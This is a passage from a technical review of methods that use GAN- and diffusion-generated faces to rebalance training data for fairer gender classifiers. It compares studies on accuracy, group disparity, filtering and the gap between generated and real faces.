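The table gives the results on FairFace's own test images. Spread is the standard deviation of accuracy across the 14 combinations of gender and race, in percentage points. "Race prediction" means the classifier also learns to predict race, a form of multi-task training that uses no generated images. CLIP is OpenAI's general image model, trained on 400 million captioned pictures. Here it has an added layer that predicts gender.

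| Training method | Accuracy (%) | Spread | Lowest group (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 94.27 | 2.01 | 89.70 |
| Variants, every batch | 95.06 | 1.67 | 91.68 |
| Variants, every second batch | 94.67 | 1.67 | 91.24 |
| Race prediction | 94.58 | 1.73 | 90.89 |
| Race prediction and variants | 94.59 | 1.66 | 91.41 |
| Race prediction, variants and uncertainty estimates | 94.70 | 1.62 | 91.55 |
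| CLIP | 96.76 | 1.10 | 94.19 |
| CLIP and variants | 96.70 | 0.99 | 94.45 |
| CLIP, race prediction, variants and uncertainty estimates | 96.70 | 1.00 | 94.32 |

The variants alone reduced the spread by 0.34 points, and race prediction alone reduced it by 0.28. For a classifier that already predicted race, adding variants reduced the spread by only 0.07 points and left accuracy unchanged, so the two benefits mostly overlap. A developer with race labels could therefore get most of the improvement on FairFace without a generator. The variants are more useful to developers without race labels.

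Accuracy was lowest for Black women in every row but one, where it was lowest for Black men. With variants in every batch, accuracy on Black women rose by two points. The published percentages are consistent with a test set of 757 Black women, so this gain amounts to 15 people. Ramachandran and Rattani report a single figure for each method and don't show how much it would vary if they repeated the training, so differences of a few hundredths in the spread aren't evidence that one method is better.

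Switching to CLIP helped far more than any of these methods. With no generated faces, the spread fell to 1.10 and accuracy on Black women rose to 94.2%. Adding variants to CLIP changed little. Part of the difference may come from CLIP's design, but a better pre-trained model is a strong alternative to generated variants.

It is also unclear how much of the benefit requires a GAN. Every photograph gets the same number of variants, so the proportions of the training set don't change, and the improvement must come from the extra variation or from the requirement that representations be consistent. Ordinary edits such as crops and colour changes might serve the same purpose. The baseline was already trained on such edits, but without the consistency requirement, and the paper didn't test that requirement with ordinary edits alone. Krishnan describes a later method that trains for consistency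 with altered versions of images and their features, and reports that it reduced bias on FairFace, UTKFace and another collection, DiveFace.

#### Why the variants stay out of backpropagation

Backpropagation computes how to change each of the network's weights during training. Ramachandran and Rattani run the variants through the network to get their representations but backpropagate only through the real photograph. The variants act as fixed reference points, and training moves the photograph's representation towards them. The researchers also exclude the variants from the averages that the network's normalisation layers use to rescale their inputs.

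Generated faces don't count fully in training because they differ systematically from real ones. With seven variants for every photograph, seven eighths of the images in a batch are generated. If they counted fully, the weights and the averages would adapt mainly to generated faces, but the classifier will eventually have to label real ones.

An experiment supports the precaution. When the variants took part in backpropagation, accuracy rose slightly, from 94.67% to 94.79%, but the spread grew from 1.67 to 2.11, no better than the baseline's 2.01, so the fairness benefit disappeared. The same generated faces can therefore improve fairness or fail to, depending on how training uses them, and average accuracy does not show which has happened.

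#### Other datasets and rejected faces

Ramachandran and Rattani also tested the FairFace-trained classifiers on three other collections, UTKFace, DiveFace and Morph. Each cell gives accuracy, then the spread in brackets, weighted by group size where the groups are unequal.

| Training method | UTKFace | DiveFace | Morph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 94.67 (1.96) | 98.45 (0.74) | 96.26 (7.67) |
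| Variants, every batch | 94.76 (2.26) | 98.60 (0.51) | 96.41 (7.72) |
| Race prediction | 94.25 (3.01) | 98.34 (0.78) | 95.02 (10.01) |
| Race prediction and variants | 94.47 (2.31) | 98.40 (0.77) | 96.21 (6.69) |
| Race prediction, variants and uncertainty estimates | 94.50 (2.27) | 98.37 (0.83) | 96.32 (6.26) |

The fairness gains don't transfer reliably to photographs from other sources. Variants alone raised accuracy a little everywhere but clearly reduced the spread only on DiveFace. Every method in the table increased the spread on UTKFace. The full combination, which had the smallest spread on FairFace among the methods without CLIP, was less accurate than the baseline on UTKFace and DiveFace. Race prediction did badly on Morph and UTKFace, and adding variants undid much of the damage, so the generator contributed more on those two datasets than on FairFace.

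The uncertainty estimates can also be used without generated faces, to reject faces with uncertain classifications. The classifier's last layer outputs an amount of evidence for each gender, and the uncertainty is 2 / (total evidence + 2). Rejecting every face with an uncertainty above 0.2 removed 4% of the images, raised accuracy by about two points and reduced the spread from 1.62 to 1.25.

These numbers suggest that about half of the rejected faces would have been mislabeled, so the classifier did no better than guessing on them. Rejecting them is sensible, but it also removes the hardest faces from the calculation. If most of those faces belong to one group, that group gets worse service while the reported spread shrinks. A fair comparison would let the baseline reject faces too and report each group's rejection rate.

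### Searching a biased generator

The methods described so far train or adapt a generator on the same photographs that the classifier learns from. Jain and colleagues instead took the existing StyleGAN2, with its 26 Indian faces in 10,000, and searched its latent space for the groups it rarely produces. The search needs no new photographs and no retraining, although it does need a classifier that labels race. For each racial group it runs as follows:

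1. Generate random faces until the classifier assigns one to the group.
2. Add small random changes to that face's latent point to get several neighbours, and put them in a queue. Keep only neighbours that lie further from the starting point, so that the search spreads outwards.
3. Take the next point from the queue and generate its face. If the classifier assigns it to the group, save it and queue its neighbours too. If not, abandon that path.
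4. Stop when the queue is empty or has reached a set limit, and begin again from a new random face.

This works because faces of the same group cluster in the latent space. Finding 1,000 Black faces took 17 minutes, compared with 14 hours by random sampling, and finding 1,000 Indian faces took 31 minutes instead of 12.5 hours. The search was roughly 50 times as fast for Black faces and 24 times as fast for Indian faces, well short of the 200 times that Jain and colleagues claim. The final set had 50,000 invented people for each of six racial groups. Latent-space editing produced 45 images of each person with different expressions, poses and lighting, for a total of 13.5 million.

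Jain and colleagues built the set for face recognition, which identifies individuals. They trained recognition models on the generated faces first and then on real photographs, because generated images are more uniform in quality. The results depended partly on which of StyleGAN2's two latent spaces the faces came from. The basic space describes each face with 512 numbers. The larger one uses 9,216, which allows more variety but gives less reliable images. For one recognition model, AdaFace, accuracy on African faces rose from 70.2% to 72.5% with faces from the basic space but fell to 68.4% with the same number of faces from the larger one. The gap between the best and worst racial groups shrank with faces from the basic space and grew with faces from the larger one.

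#### Results on gender classification

The 2023 study didn't test gender classification. Its extended version, *Zero-Shot Demographically Unbiased Image Generation From an Existing Biased StyleGAN* (Jain, Dholakia and colleagues, 2024), tested it on FairFace and UTKFace. On both datasets, models trained first on the generated faces did better than FairGRAPE, which reduces bias by removing selected connections from a network. But they weren't significantly better than models trained only on the real photographs.

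On FairFace, overall accuracy rose somewhat and the gap between men and women narrowed, but the differences between racial groups grew slightly. This is odd because the set was balanced by race and not by gender. It suggests that the benefit came from training on more faces rather than from the racial balance.

Jain and colleagues attribute the small effect to FairFace and UTKFace already being balanced, and expect larger gains on unbalanced data. This explanation is reasonable for FairFace but less convincing for UTKFace, which they describe elsewhere in the paper as racially unbalanced. NYU Tandon, the engineering school where most of the team worked, announced that the faces were "similarly effective" for making gender and ethnicity classifiers fairer, but the results don't support a claim that strong.

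The generated set also has mostly male Middle Eastern faces, a flaw that matters more for gender classification than for face recognition. Jain and colleagues suggest that the race classifier was biased or that StyleGAN2's latent space contains hardly any Middle Eastern women. Either way, balancing by race produced a strong gender imbalance within one racial group. A classifier trained on these faces could learn to label Middle Eastern faces "man" by default, the kind of error that balancing should prevent.

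The extended version can search for a race and a gender together, but then each face must satisfy two classifiers, and one wrong label ends that search path. Those classifiers come from DeepFace, one of the two tools that did worst on Black women in *Aesthetics as Structural Harm*. If DeepFace labels many Black women as men, the search will discard their faces and keep those that DeepFace most readily labels as women. The new training set would then lack the faces that existing classifiers get wrong.

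### Why work moved to diffusion models

Jain and colleagues expected their generated minority faces to be less varied because StyleGAN2 had learned from few photographs of those groups. They expected even less variety for combinations such as Middle Eastern women. They had also tried starting from real photographs, as Ramachandran and Rattani do, but the generator often produced unclear or "demonic" faces, especially for groups that were scarce in its training data. Ramachandran and Rattani probably avoided some of this problem by adapting the generator to FairFace, but that requires a large, diverse set of real faces, which a developer with an unbalanced dataset usually doesn't have.

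Text-to-image diffusion models ease both problems, because they are trained on far larger and more varied sets of pictures and users can describe the face they want in a prompt instead of fitting boundaries or searching from one face to the next. Jain and colleagues note that diffusion models produce more diverse images but need more computing time. A GAN needs only one pass through its network for each face, so producing 13.5 million images would take much more computing time with a diffusion model.

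## Producing the missing faces with text-to-image models

Basu and colleagues compared four ways of generating the missing images with Stable Diffusion, ranging from prompts alone to dozens of small fine-tuned models. They generated 5,000 images per group with each method for UTKFace, CelebA and Waterbirds. They used version 1.4, from 2022, so the ranking of the methods is more informative today than the quality of the images.

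### Prompting alone

The simplest method uses only a prompt, such as "photo of a male adult" for UTKFace. To generate people who aren't blond for CelebA's hair-colour task, Basu and colleagues put "blond hair" in a negative prompt, a second text that describes what the image should leave out.

The generator doesn't always follow such prompts. More than half of the pictures for "waterbird on land" contained water, even with "water" in the negative prompt. Images that match the prompt can still look different from those in the dataset. The pasted birds in Waterbirds often look unnatural, whereas Stable Diffusion produces polished pictures.

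Varying the prompts and editing the pictures can help. In *A Data-Centric Approach to Pedestrian Attribute Recognition*, Alonso, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) filled a prompt template with different poses, backgrounds, viewpoints and clothes. They then shrank and blurred the pictures and added noise to imitate surveillance cameras. They measured the effect with the F1 score, which combines the share of positives a classifier finds with the share of its positive answers that are right. For recognising people under 16, the best F1 rose from 75.8 to 78.7 on one image collection and from 70.1 to 72.8 on another. On a third, no amount of generated data improved on the original 59.0. *AIM-Fair* (2025) uses a language model to write varied prompts for balanced sets of faces.

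### Fine-tuning on each group

The second method continues training Stable Diffusion on real photographs from one group at a time. To make this affordable, Basu and colleagues used low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. It freezes each large weight matrix W and learns a small correction, so that the network uses

W + B × A,

where B has only 16 columns and A only 16 rows. For a matrix of 1,000 by 1,000, the correction has 32,000 numbers instead of a million. Every group contributes as many photographs as the smallest group has, which is 103 for UTKFace and 1,387 for CelebA. Training takes 200 steps per group.

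DreamBooth, the third method, adds a made-up word, written here as V, to the prompt. Its inventors designed it to learn one particular object, such as someone's dog, from three to five pictures. Basu and colleagues instead trained one DreamBooth model per group on 100 photographs, with prompts such as "photo of a V male person". V comes to stand for whatever the photographs share that the other words don't describe, such as framing and lighting. In UTKFace it also has to represent age, because the prompt doesn't mention it.

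Photos of a hundred different people have much less in common than a hundred photos of one dog. The girls' faces generated with DreamBooth from UTKFace photos covered only a narrow range of ages and ethnic backgrounds.

### One model per cluster

Clustered DreamBooth, the fourth method, divides each group into clusters of similar pictures and uses LoRA to train a separate DreamBooth model on each cluster. To form the clusters, the CLIP model turns each photograph into a list of numbers, with similar lists for similar pictures, and a clustering algorithm groups the lists. The number of clusters per group is the size of the smallest group divided by 20, up to a maximum of 20, which gives 5 for UTKFace and 20 for CelebA.

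| Method | Real photographs per group | Models, UTKFace | Models, CelebA | Worst-group accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting alone | none | 0 | 0 | 71.3 |
| LoRA | size of the smallest group | 4 | 4 | 72.8 |
| DreamBooth | 100 | 4 | 4 | 76.2 |
| Clustered DreamBooth | about 20 or more per cluster | 20 | 80 | 79.1 |

The last column averages the results on all three datasets, each in its original version and in a much more unbalanced one. On UTKFace, fine-tuning a single DreamBooth model per group gave worse results than prompting alone. Basu and colleagues don't report training times. Generating 5,000 images per group at 50 denoising steps each takes at least 250,000 passes through the network.

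Clustering also changes the mix of faces within a group, because each cluster supplies the same number of generated images. With five clusters, one that holds a tenth of the real photographs supplies a fifth of the generated ones, so unusual faces make up a larger share of the generated images than of the real ones. In CelebA, some clusters consisted of older people, people with darker skin or athletes, so clustering also helps balance these traits without needing labels for them.

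*SAGE* (Luo, Zhao and Liu, 2026) fine-tunes a single copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 for all clusters and gives each cluster its own learned word. The method doesn't need group labels and generates more images for small clusters. Worst-group accuracy on CelebA's hair-colour task was 85.7%, compared with 84.1% for clustered DreamBooth. Most of the improvement came from retraining the classifier's last layer on a balanced set of generated images. Adding generated images to the training set without that step raised worst-group accuracy only from 44.6% to 49.8%. *ChimeraLoRA* (2026) works with individual images instead of clusters. Its correction to the model's weights combines a part shared by all images of a class, for variety, with a separate part for each image, for detail.

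### Filtering the images with CLIP

Even a fine-tuned generator produces some images that don't match the request. CLIP can help to find them because it represents text and images in the same space, which makes it possible to measure how well a picture matches a description. Basu and colleagues gave each generated image the score

α × (similarity to the label text) + (1 − α) × (similarity to the group's centre),

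with α = 0.5. The label text is "Photo of a" followed by the target label. The centre is the average of the CLIP lists for the group's real photographs. They kept the 75% of images with the highest scores, or 3,750 per group.

Suppose one image scores 0.26 for the text and 0.70 for the centre, and another scores 0.28 and 0.60. The averages are 0.48 and 0.44, so the first ranks higher although it matches the text less well. Even with equal weights, the score that varies more between images has more effect on the ranking.

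The label text for UTKFace gives only the gender. A generated boy in the adult men's group would still match "male", so only the similarity to the centre can show that the age is wrong.

The table shows worst-group accuracy with clustered DreamBooth under different filters.

| Images kept | Waterbirds | CelebA | UTKFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best on both scores | 88.1 | 84.1 | 76.0 |
| Best match to the text | 87.0 | 83.8 | 72.7 |
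| Closest to the centre | 84.7 | 83.3 | 68.8 |
| Random selection | 84.9 | 81.1 | 73.0 |

Selecting images with both scores gave about three points more than random selection on every dataset. On UTKFace, neither score helped on its own, and choosing the images closest to the centre was four points worse than choosing at random. Those images are the most typical of the group, so choosing only them may remove useful variety.

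The benefit is less certain because, on Waterbirds, keeping all of the images gave 88.1%, the same as keeping the best 75%. The number of images made no clear difference in other tests, so the lower figure for random selection may be partly chance.

Filtering can also undo the balance. In *SynthFaces*, Karpukhin, Bobkov and colleagues (2026) removed oddly coloured images, near-duplicates, and faces that several vision-language models judged to be flawed or mislabelled. Before filtering, the ages were almost perfectly even, with a score of 0.0001 on a measure where zero means no imbalance. Afterwards the score was 0.12, because the problem images were more common at some ages than at others. Basu and colleagues keep the same number of faces from each group, which prevents imbalance between groups, but their filter could still remove more faces of one race than another within a group.

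### Measuring the distance to real photographs

The usual measure of how closely generated images match real ones is the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID. A network called Inception, trained to recognise objects, turns each image into a list of features. FID compares the averages of those features, m, and the way they vary together, recorded in a covariance matrix C, for real (r) and generated (g) images:

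FID = |m_r − m_g|² + Tr(C_r + C_g − 2(C_r C_g)^½).

Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With a single feature, the formula reduces to the squared difference between the averages plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. If real faces average 5 with a standard deviation of 2, and generated faces average 6 with a standard deviation of 1, the FID is 1 + 1 = 2. A lower FID is better. A generator can score badly because its images differ from real ones on average, because they vary too little, or both.

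Basu and colleagues measured the FID for each group in CelebA, though not for LoRA.

| Method | Non-blond women | Non-blond men | Blond women | Blond men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting alone | 128.6 | 133.5 | 78.1 | 92.5 |
| DreamBooth | 71.0 | 69.2 | 47.0 | 58.5 |
| Clustered DreamBooth | 58.7 | 56.5 | 38.5 | 46.9 |

Clustered DreamBooth roughly halved the distance for every group. Its advantage over a single DreamBooth model may come partly from training on more photographs, since the single model used only 100 per group. The table doesn't give the distance between two separate sets of real photographs, so we can't tell how far 46.9 is from the best achievable value.

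Comparisons between columns are less reliable than comparisons within one. Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2026), in *CompDiff enables fair and zero shot medical image generation across demographic intersections*, found that small samples inflate FID, although correcting for this rarely changed which generator did best within a group. CelebA's training set has only 1,387 blond men, fewer than the 2,048 features in Inception's usual output, so the FID scores for blond men are probably too high. Even so, prompting alone did worse on both non-blond groups than on blond men, so a group that is scarce in the dataset isn't necessarily the one the generator gets most wrong.

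A smaller distance doesn't guarantee more useful images either. Liang, Tureci and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Generative Models for Contextual Debiasing*, tested this on photographs of objects in unusual settings. Adding images generated from plain prompts left worst-group accuracy about the same, at 33.5% compared with 35.0% without them. Learning new words from each real image, to keep the generated images close to the dataset, raised it to 49.2%. But another method reached the same figure without fine-tuning the generator, by steering it towards images for which an existing classifier's predictions were uncertain.

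### Groups with almost no real photographs

All three fine-tuning methods need real examples of the group. To test what happens without them, Basu and colleagues raised the bias ratio to 99.9%. If UTKFace's adult women and boys kept their original numbers, about seven photographs would remain for adult men and girls combined.

They solve this by fine-tuning a model on the opposite gender and using the prompt to switch it. Blond men come from a model trained on blond women, and UTKFace girls from one trained on boys. The prompt for girls emphasizes "female" with double brackets, and the negative prompt includes "male". Leaving V out of the prompt gave more accurate images, presumably because V had come to mean a boy. Even without V, the fine-tuned weights carry over some of the dataset's style.

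Clustered DreamBooth worked well on two datasets, with worst-group accuracy falling only from 84.1% to 81.8% on CelebA and from 88.1% to 84.2% on Waterbirds. Group-DRO, which relies on the few real examples, fell from 88.9% to 27.2% on CelebA and from 91.4% to 23.5% on Waterbirds. The simpler LoRA method did worse than prompting alone on all three datasets, and both versions of DreamBooth also did worse than prompting alone on UTKFace.

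Basu and colleagues found that many of the pictures of girls that clustered DreamBooth generated for UTKFace were greyscale, although the negative prompt was meant to prevent this. Some pictures showed boys, and others showed girls but did not resemble the dataset's pictures.

The filter couldn't catch all of these. There were too few real girls for a reliable centre, so the score used only the match to "female", and a picture of a girl in the wrong style passes that test. Keeping a fixed 75% of the images also lets errors through when there are many. If 2,000 of the 5,000 images showed boys, at least 750 boys would remain.

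The choice of starting group probably made things worse. When the prompt fails to turn a blond woman into a blond man, the picture still shows blond hair, so the hair-colour label is correct. But when it fails to turn a boy into a girl, a boy enters the training set labelled "female". For a gender classifier, it would be safer to start from a model trained on adult women and prompt for a child, because a failure would produce another woman. Her picture wouldn't help the classifier with girls, but its gender label would be correct. Basu and colleagues don't report trying this.

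Diffusion models struggle more generally with combinations of attributes they haven't learned. In *Compositional World Knowledge leads to High Utility Synthetic data* (2025), models trained on CelebA without any blond women produced the wrong gender or blended the two attributes incorrectly when prompted for blond women. *CoInD* (2025) attributes such failures to models learning to link attributes that occur together in the training data. It proposes adding a penalty during training that pushes the model to treat these attributes as independent.

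Ibrahim and colleagues tried a related approach on medical images. Their generator encodes age, sex and race separately and then combines them, instead of describing the patient only in the prompt. They removed 16 combinations of these attributes from a set of chest X-rays, then used the generator to produce images of them. For every combination, the average FID was lower than with a generator that relied on the prompt. The method needs demographic labels and enough images to learn each attribute from other groups, and they didn't test it on faces.

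### Newer generators

The 2026 studies don't repeat the UTKFace test, but they show that a newer generator isn't necessarily a better source of training images. In *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026) used thirteen generators to make training sets for 200 kinds of object, then trained classifiers on the generated images alone and tested them on real photographs. When the prompt was only the class name, accuracy was 45.5% for Stable Diffusion 1.5, 19.3% for Flux-dev (2024) and 9.9% for Qwen-Image (2025), compared with 73.0% for training on real photographs.

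Newer models follow prompts more closely, but they tend to produce similar pictures when the prompt is short. Detailed captions helped them considerably, but Adamkiewicz and colleagues got those captions by describing real training images, and a nearly empty group has few of those.

Karpukhin and colleagues found a similar problem with faces from FLUX.2. Naming a different age, race and gender in each prompt balanced the groups much better than using a generic prompt. But the average face-recognition distance between a face and its closest match fell from 0.257 to 0.201. Their own method reached 0.751. It first generates the list of numbers that a face-recognition network would assign to a new person with the chosen attributes, then uses a diffusion model to generate an image of that person.

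Fine-tuning a newer model on a small group is practical. In *Few-Shot Synthetic Data Generation with Diffusion Models for Downstream Vision Tasks*, Dushenev, Karpov and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned FLUX.2 on about 50 images of a rare class in 200 steps on a single 80 GB GPU, and they used no filter.

| Generated images per real one | F1, tile cracks | F1, chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.051 | 0.193 |
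| 1 | 0.242 | 0.407 |
| 4 | 0.296 | 0.686 |
| 10 | 0.251 | 0.615 |
| 20 | 0.235 | 0.537 |

The X-ray gains are less impressive than they look, because at four generated images per real one, the area under the precision–recall curve fell from 0.846 to 0.677. The classifier found more of the rare cases but became worse at ranking them above the others. On the tiles, both measures improved. F1 peaked at the four-to-one ratio on both tasks, but fully balancing UTKFace would take about 55 generated faces for every real adult man.

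Yadav, Sharma and Yadav (2026), in *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning*, keep the real bird in each Waterbirds picture and use a FLUX model to repaint the background. Combined with Group-DRO and an extra training stage, this gave a worst-group accuracy of 92.5%, compared with 91.6% for Group-DRO alone. Repainting suits tasks where the misleading cue lies outside the subject, but it doesn't supply the new faces needed by a gender classifier whose training data lacks adult men.

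## How generated faces differ from real ones

Adding generated faces to a group changes its share of the training set and, because generators are imperfect, also changes what the group's faces look like. The *synthetic-real gap* is the distance between a group's generated and real images.

Ma and colleagues measure the difference between generated and real faces as a total variation distance. This is the largest difference, across all features and combinations of features, in how often they occur in generated and real images. The distance is 0 if the two sources are identical and 1 if no image could have come from both. It also determines the accuracy of the best possible detector, which is (1 + distance) / 2 on an equal mix of real and generated faces. At a distance of 0.2, that accuracy is 60%. If a detector is right 90% of the time, the distance must be at least 0.8.

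### Which groups bear the error

Suppose a share g of a group's training images comes from the generator, and the group's gap is ε. The group in the training set is then g × ε away from the real one. If every UTKFace group had a gap of 0.2, full balancing of the reduced dataset would give these distances:

| Group | Generated share | Distance from real faces |
|---|---|---|
| Adult women | 0% | 0 |
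| Boys | 84% | 0.17 |
| Girls | 89% | 0.18 |
| Adult men | 98% | 0.20 |

All of the error falls on the three groups that balancing should help, and adult men have the most. Their error is only slightly larger than boys' in this table, but the gap between their generated and real faces may also be wider, because a fine-tuned generator has just 103 photographs of them to learn from. In CelebA, though, the scarcest group's generated faces didn't always differ the most from its real photographs.

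Even a modest difference between generated and real faces can cause many errors. Suppose 20% of real adult men and 10% of adult women have a certain kind of face, but only 5% of the generated men have it. In a balanced set of real photographs, two thirds of the adults with this kind of face are men, so the classifier labels it "man". After balancing with generated men, only 5.3% of the men in the training set, real and generated, have it. Men are then 35% of the adults with this kind of face, so the classifier labels it "woman" and mislabels the 20% of real adult men who have it.

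For the whole training set, Ma and colleagues average the distances of the four groups, which gives 0.135 in the UTKFace example. They prove that, with unlimited data, the average error rate across the groups is at most twice this number, or 27 percentage points, above the best possible rate. The actual loss may be smaller, but to guarantee a loss of at most one point, each gap would have to be about 0.007, and the best detector would then be right only 50.4% of the time. The theorem therefore gives only a weak guarantee for any generator whose images a detector can recognise.

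Many differences between real and generated images may have nothing to do with gender. If the classifier uses a frozen pre-trained network, only differences in that network's features matter, and the distance between real and generated features can't be larger than the distance between the images.

The Equal Opportunity gap is more sensitive to small errors. Ma and colleagues' guarantee for full balancing subtracts a term that grows with the square root of the combined error, so cutting the generator's error to a quarter only halves that term.

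### What the generator fills in

A prompt such as "photo of a male adult" leaves most of the face unspecified, so the model fills in the rest. *Hallucination as an Upper Bound* (2025) calls these additions attribute hallucination and distinguishes them from cases where the model gets a requested detail wrong. The additions tend to follow the training data. Huber, Luu and colleagues found in *Bias and Diversity in Synthetic-based Face Recognition* that face generators roughly reproduced the mix of genders, ethnicities, ages and head positions in the photographs they were trained on.

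Text-to-image models have strong defaults, and newer versions don't reliably weaken them. In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown (2026) used four generations of Stable Diffusion to produce 8,000 images of people in 20 occupations, using only gender-neutral prompts.

| Model | Male faces (%) | White faces (%) | Shortfall of women against the US workforce (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SD 1.5 | 77.0 | 56.7 | 27.1 |
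| SD 2.1 | 77.3 | 57.1 | 27.6 |
| SDXL | 81.0 | 60.7 | 31.2 |
| SD 3 Medium | 70.1 | 62.0 | 20.4 |

The models' tendency to generate men by default increased before it decreased, while the share of white faces rose with each new generation of models. About 48% of US scientists are women, but women appeared in only 1% to 18% of the models' pictures of scientists.

Naming the gender in the prompt can overcome a generator's male default, but its other defaults, such as those for age and race, remain. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* gave eight models a prompt that named no personal attributes. For six of them, more than 80% of the faces fell in the 20–39 age range, and for three, more than 80% were white. UTKFace counts anyone aged 20 or over as an adult, so prompting for a "male adult" would probably produce too few older men. The UTKFace split also leaves out everyone aged 11 to 19, but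 a generator may well draw a twelve-year-old when prompted for a "male child".

Checking one attribute at a time can miss a shortage of faces that combine several attributes. Of the faces from Stable Diffusion 3.5, 97% were young, 17% female and 14% Black. If these attributes were independent, 2.3% of the faces would be young Black women, but only 0.6% were. Four of the eight models produced no young Black women in 1,000 images. A developer who needs a particular combination therefore has to ask for the whole combination and then count how many of the generated faces have it.

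Varying the scene in a prompt does not vary the people as reliably as naming their attributes does. *ContextBias* (2026) placed people in different contexts and measured how far 30 attributes stayed concentrated on the same few values. Age range was among the most concentrated, with a score of 0.978, while expression and accessories varied more. Prompts that vary only the background and clothes may therefore produce people of about the same age.

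### Attributes that change together

Adding a word to the prompt can make the faces more varied in one respect and less varied in another. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* generated 1,000 faces per model for each of six emotions and for a neutral prompt. Asking for an angry person cut the average share of faces aged 20–39 from 80.3% to 40.4% and raised the share aged 40–59 from 7.5% to 53.8%. Asking for disgust raised the share of white faces from 49.0% to 81.4% and cut the share of Asian faces from 26.3% to 2.1%. All four negative emotions raised the share of male faces. When the prompt asked for anger, half of the models generated too few women for the study to analyse the women separately.

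These prompts didn't name a gender, so the study doesn't show how the model would depict "an angry woman". It may make her older or give her a more masculine face. Either change would matter to a developer who adds emotion words to get more varied expressions. Using the same words equally often for every group would at least keep anger from becoming a sign of one gender, but it wouldn't stop age and race from changing with the expression.

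The prompt's language can also change how often women appear. Images from Kolors, a Chinese model, showed women 46.2% of the time for a neutral English prompt and 0.3% of the time for a neutral Chinese one. The other three Chinese models showed no such effect.

Attractiveness is a more direct problem because some models link it to gender by default. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* compared faces from neutral prompts with faces the same model generated as "attractive" or "unattractive". For each race and gender, it used CLIP's representation of the images to measure how much closer the neutral faces were on average to the attractive faces than to the unattractive ones. With Stable Diffusion 2.1, neutral faces of both genders were closer to the unattractive set. With version 3.5, neutral faces of women were closer to the attractive set, and those of men were closer to the unattractive set.

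In a training set built from such faces, some of the difference between the genders would come from the generator. A classifier could learn to treat conventional beauty as a sign of a woman, and then mislabel real women who lack it. The three existing classifiers that the study tested show a related pattern. They misclassified women's faces more often than men's, especially when the prompt had included a negative trait such as "untrustworthy". The study didn't train a classifier on the faces, so the effect on training remains a hypothesis.

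### Equal counts without equal variety

A group can have the right number of images even if many of them show much the same person. Karpukhin and colleagues, who built SynthFaces to be balanced across age, race and gender, provide the clearest measurements of this problem. Their sampler generates a face-recognition description of each new person, and a diffusion model then draws the face. They trained the sampler on about 50,000 such descriptions of real photographs. Filters cut the initial 28,000 generated people to about 15,000, and two other generators then placed each person in about ten scenes, for a total of 150,000 images.

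Karpukhin and colleagues measured the balance and diversity of 1,000 faces from each source in their comparison with a fast version of FLUX.2.

| Source | Label divergence | Identity diversity |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2, generic prompt | 0.891 | 0.257 |
| FLUX.2, balanced prompts | 0.101 | 0.201 |
| SynthFaces sampler | 0.037 | 0.751 |

Label divergence is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the labels from an even distribution, averaged over age, race and gender. It is 0 when the labels are evenly distributed. Identity diversity is the average face-recognition distance between a face and its closest match. A distance near 0 means the network would identify the two faces as the same person, and a distance near 1 means it would detect no similarity between them.

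Balanced prompts removed almost nine tenths of FLUX.2's imbalance. Label counts would have shown this improvement but not the loss of diversity. A classifier learns little more from a thousand near-copies of one man than from one photograph of him, so a group's effective size can be far smaller than its number of images.

The comparison favours the SynthFaces sampler, which works directly with the same kind of face-recognition features that the diversity measure uses. The prompts for FLUX.2 also varied only the demographic terms, and more detailed descriptions might have produced more varied people. Even so, FLUX.2's score of 0.201 is low, and it comes from the simplest way of balancing a dataset with a text-to-image model.

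The sampler had the same weakness on a smaller scale. Some of the people it generated were nearly identical, mostly in combinations of age and race that were rare in its training data. Karpukhin and colleagues removed the closest matches in those groups, one of the filtering steps that upset the balance between ages. After filtering, the age divergence had risen to 0.121, which is about as uneven as a 74 to 26 split between two classes. The gender divergence rose to 0.0036, equivalent to a split of about 54 to 46. The FID improved from 65.6 to 57.7, so a developer who watched only image quality would have thought the dataset was getting better. The remedy is to generate more faces for the groups that lose the most and filter again, but the generator produces the fewest distinct faces for those groups.

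#### Skin tone

Skin tone can also vary too little within a group. *Bias Amplification in Stable Diffusion's Representation of Stigma Through Skin Tones* (2025) measured how far the skin tone in each image differed from the average for its prompt, on a scale that matches human colour perception. For prompts without a stigmatised identity, the average difference was about 8 in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1. When the prompt included a stigmatised identity, about 60% of images fell below that average, and about 30% were below 5, where people may not notice much difference. SDXL produced the least varied skin tones, although people preferred its pictures.

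*A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (Mucher, Pham and colleagues, 2026) found that generated faces varied least when the prompt named an ethnicity. This complicates balancing a dataset by race, because naming the ethnicity is the obvious way to do it.

Mucher and colleagues' audit shows that how closely a generator matches population counts has little to do with how varied its faces are. They gave three generators 150 prompts that mentioned an occupation, a place or a surname, generated 100 images per prompt, and compared the results with US census data. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo differed most from the census overall but produced the widest range of skin tones. Google's Imagen 4 Fast produced more white faces than the other two, and its skin tones were lighter and more uniform.

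#### What generated sets leave out

*Massively Annotated Datasets for Assessment of Synthetic and Real Data* (Neto, Mamede and colleagues, 2024) compares two real face datasets with two generated ones, one from a GAN and one from a diffusion model. An automatic classifier labelled 45 attributes in all four. The generated faces were mostly white, with fewer beards than the real ones and hardly any heavy make-up.

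Neto and colleagues also computed the KL divergence in both directions, because it is larger when the set standing in for the other lacks something than when it has something extra. Suppose 20% of real faces have beards but only 1% of generated ones do. The divergence is 0.43 if generated faces stand in for real ones, and 0.18 if real faces stand in for generated ones. They found this kind of asymmetry across the attributes as a whole. The real sets covered nearly everything in the generated sets, while the generated sets missed much of what was in the real ones.

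These generators are old. The generated sets also contained more women than the real sets, which explains at least part of the shortage of beards, so the comparison doesn't show whether generated men have fewer beards than real men. A developer balancing a gender classifier needs to know this, and would have to compare real and generated faces separately within each group.

### Wrong labels and artefacts

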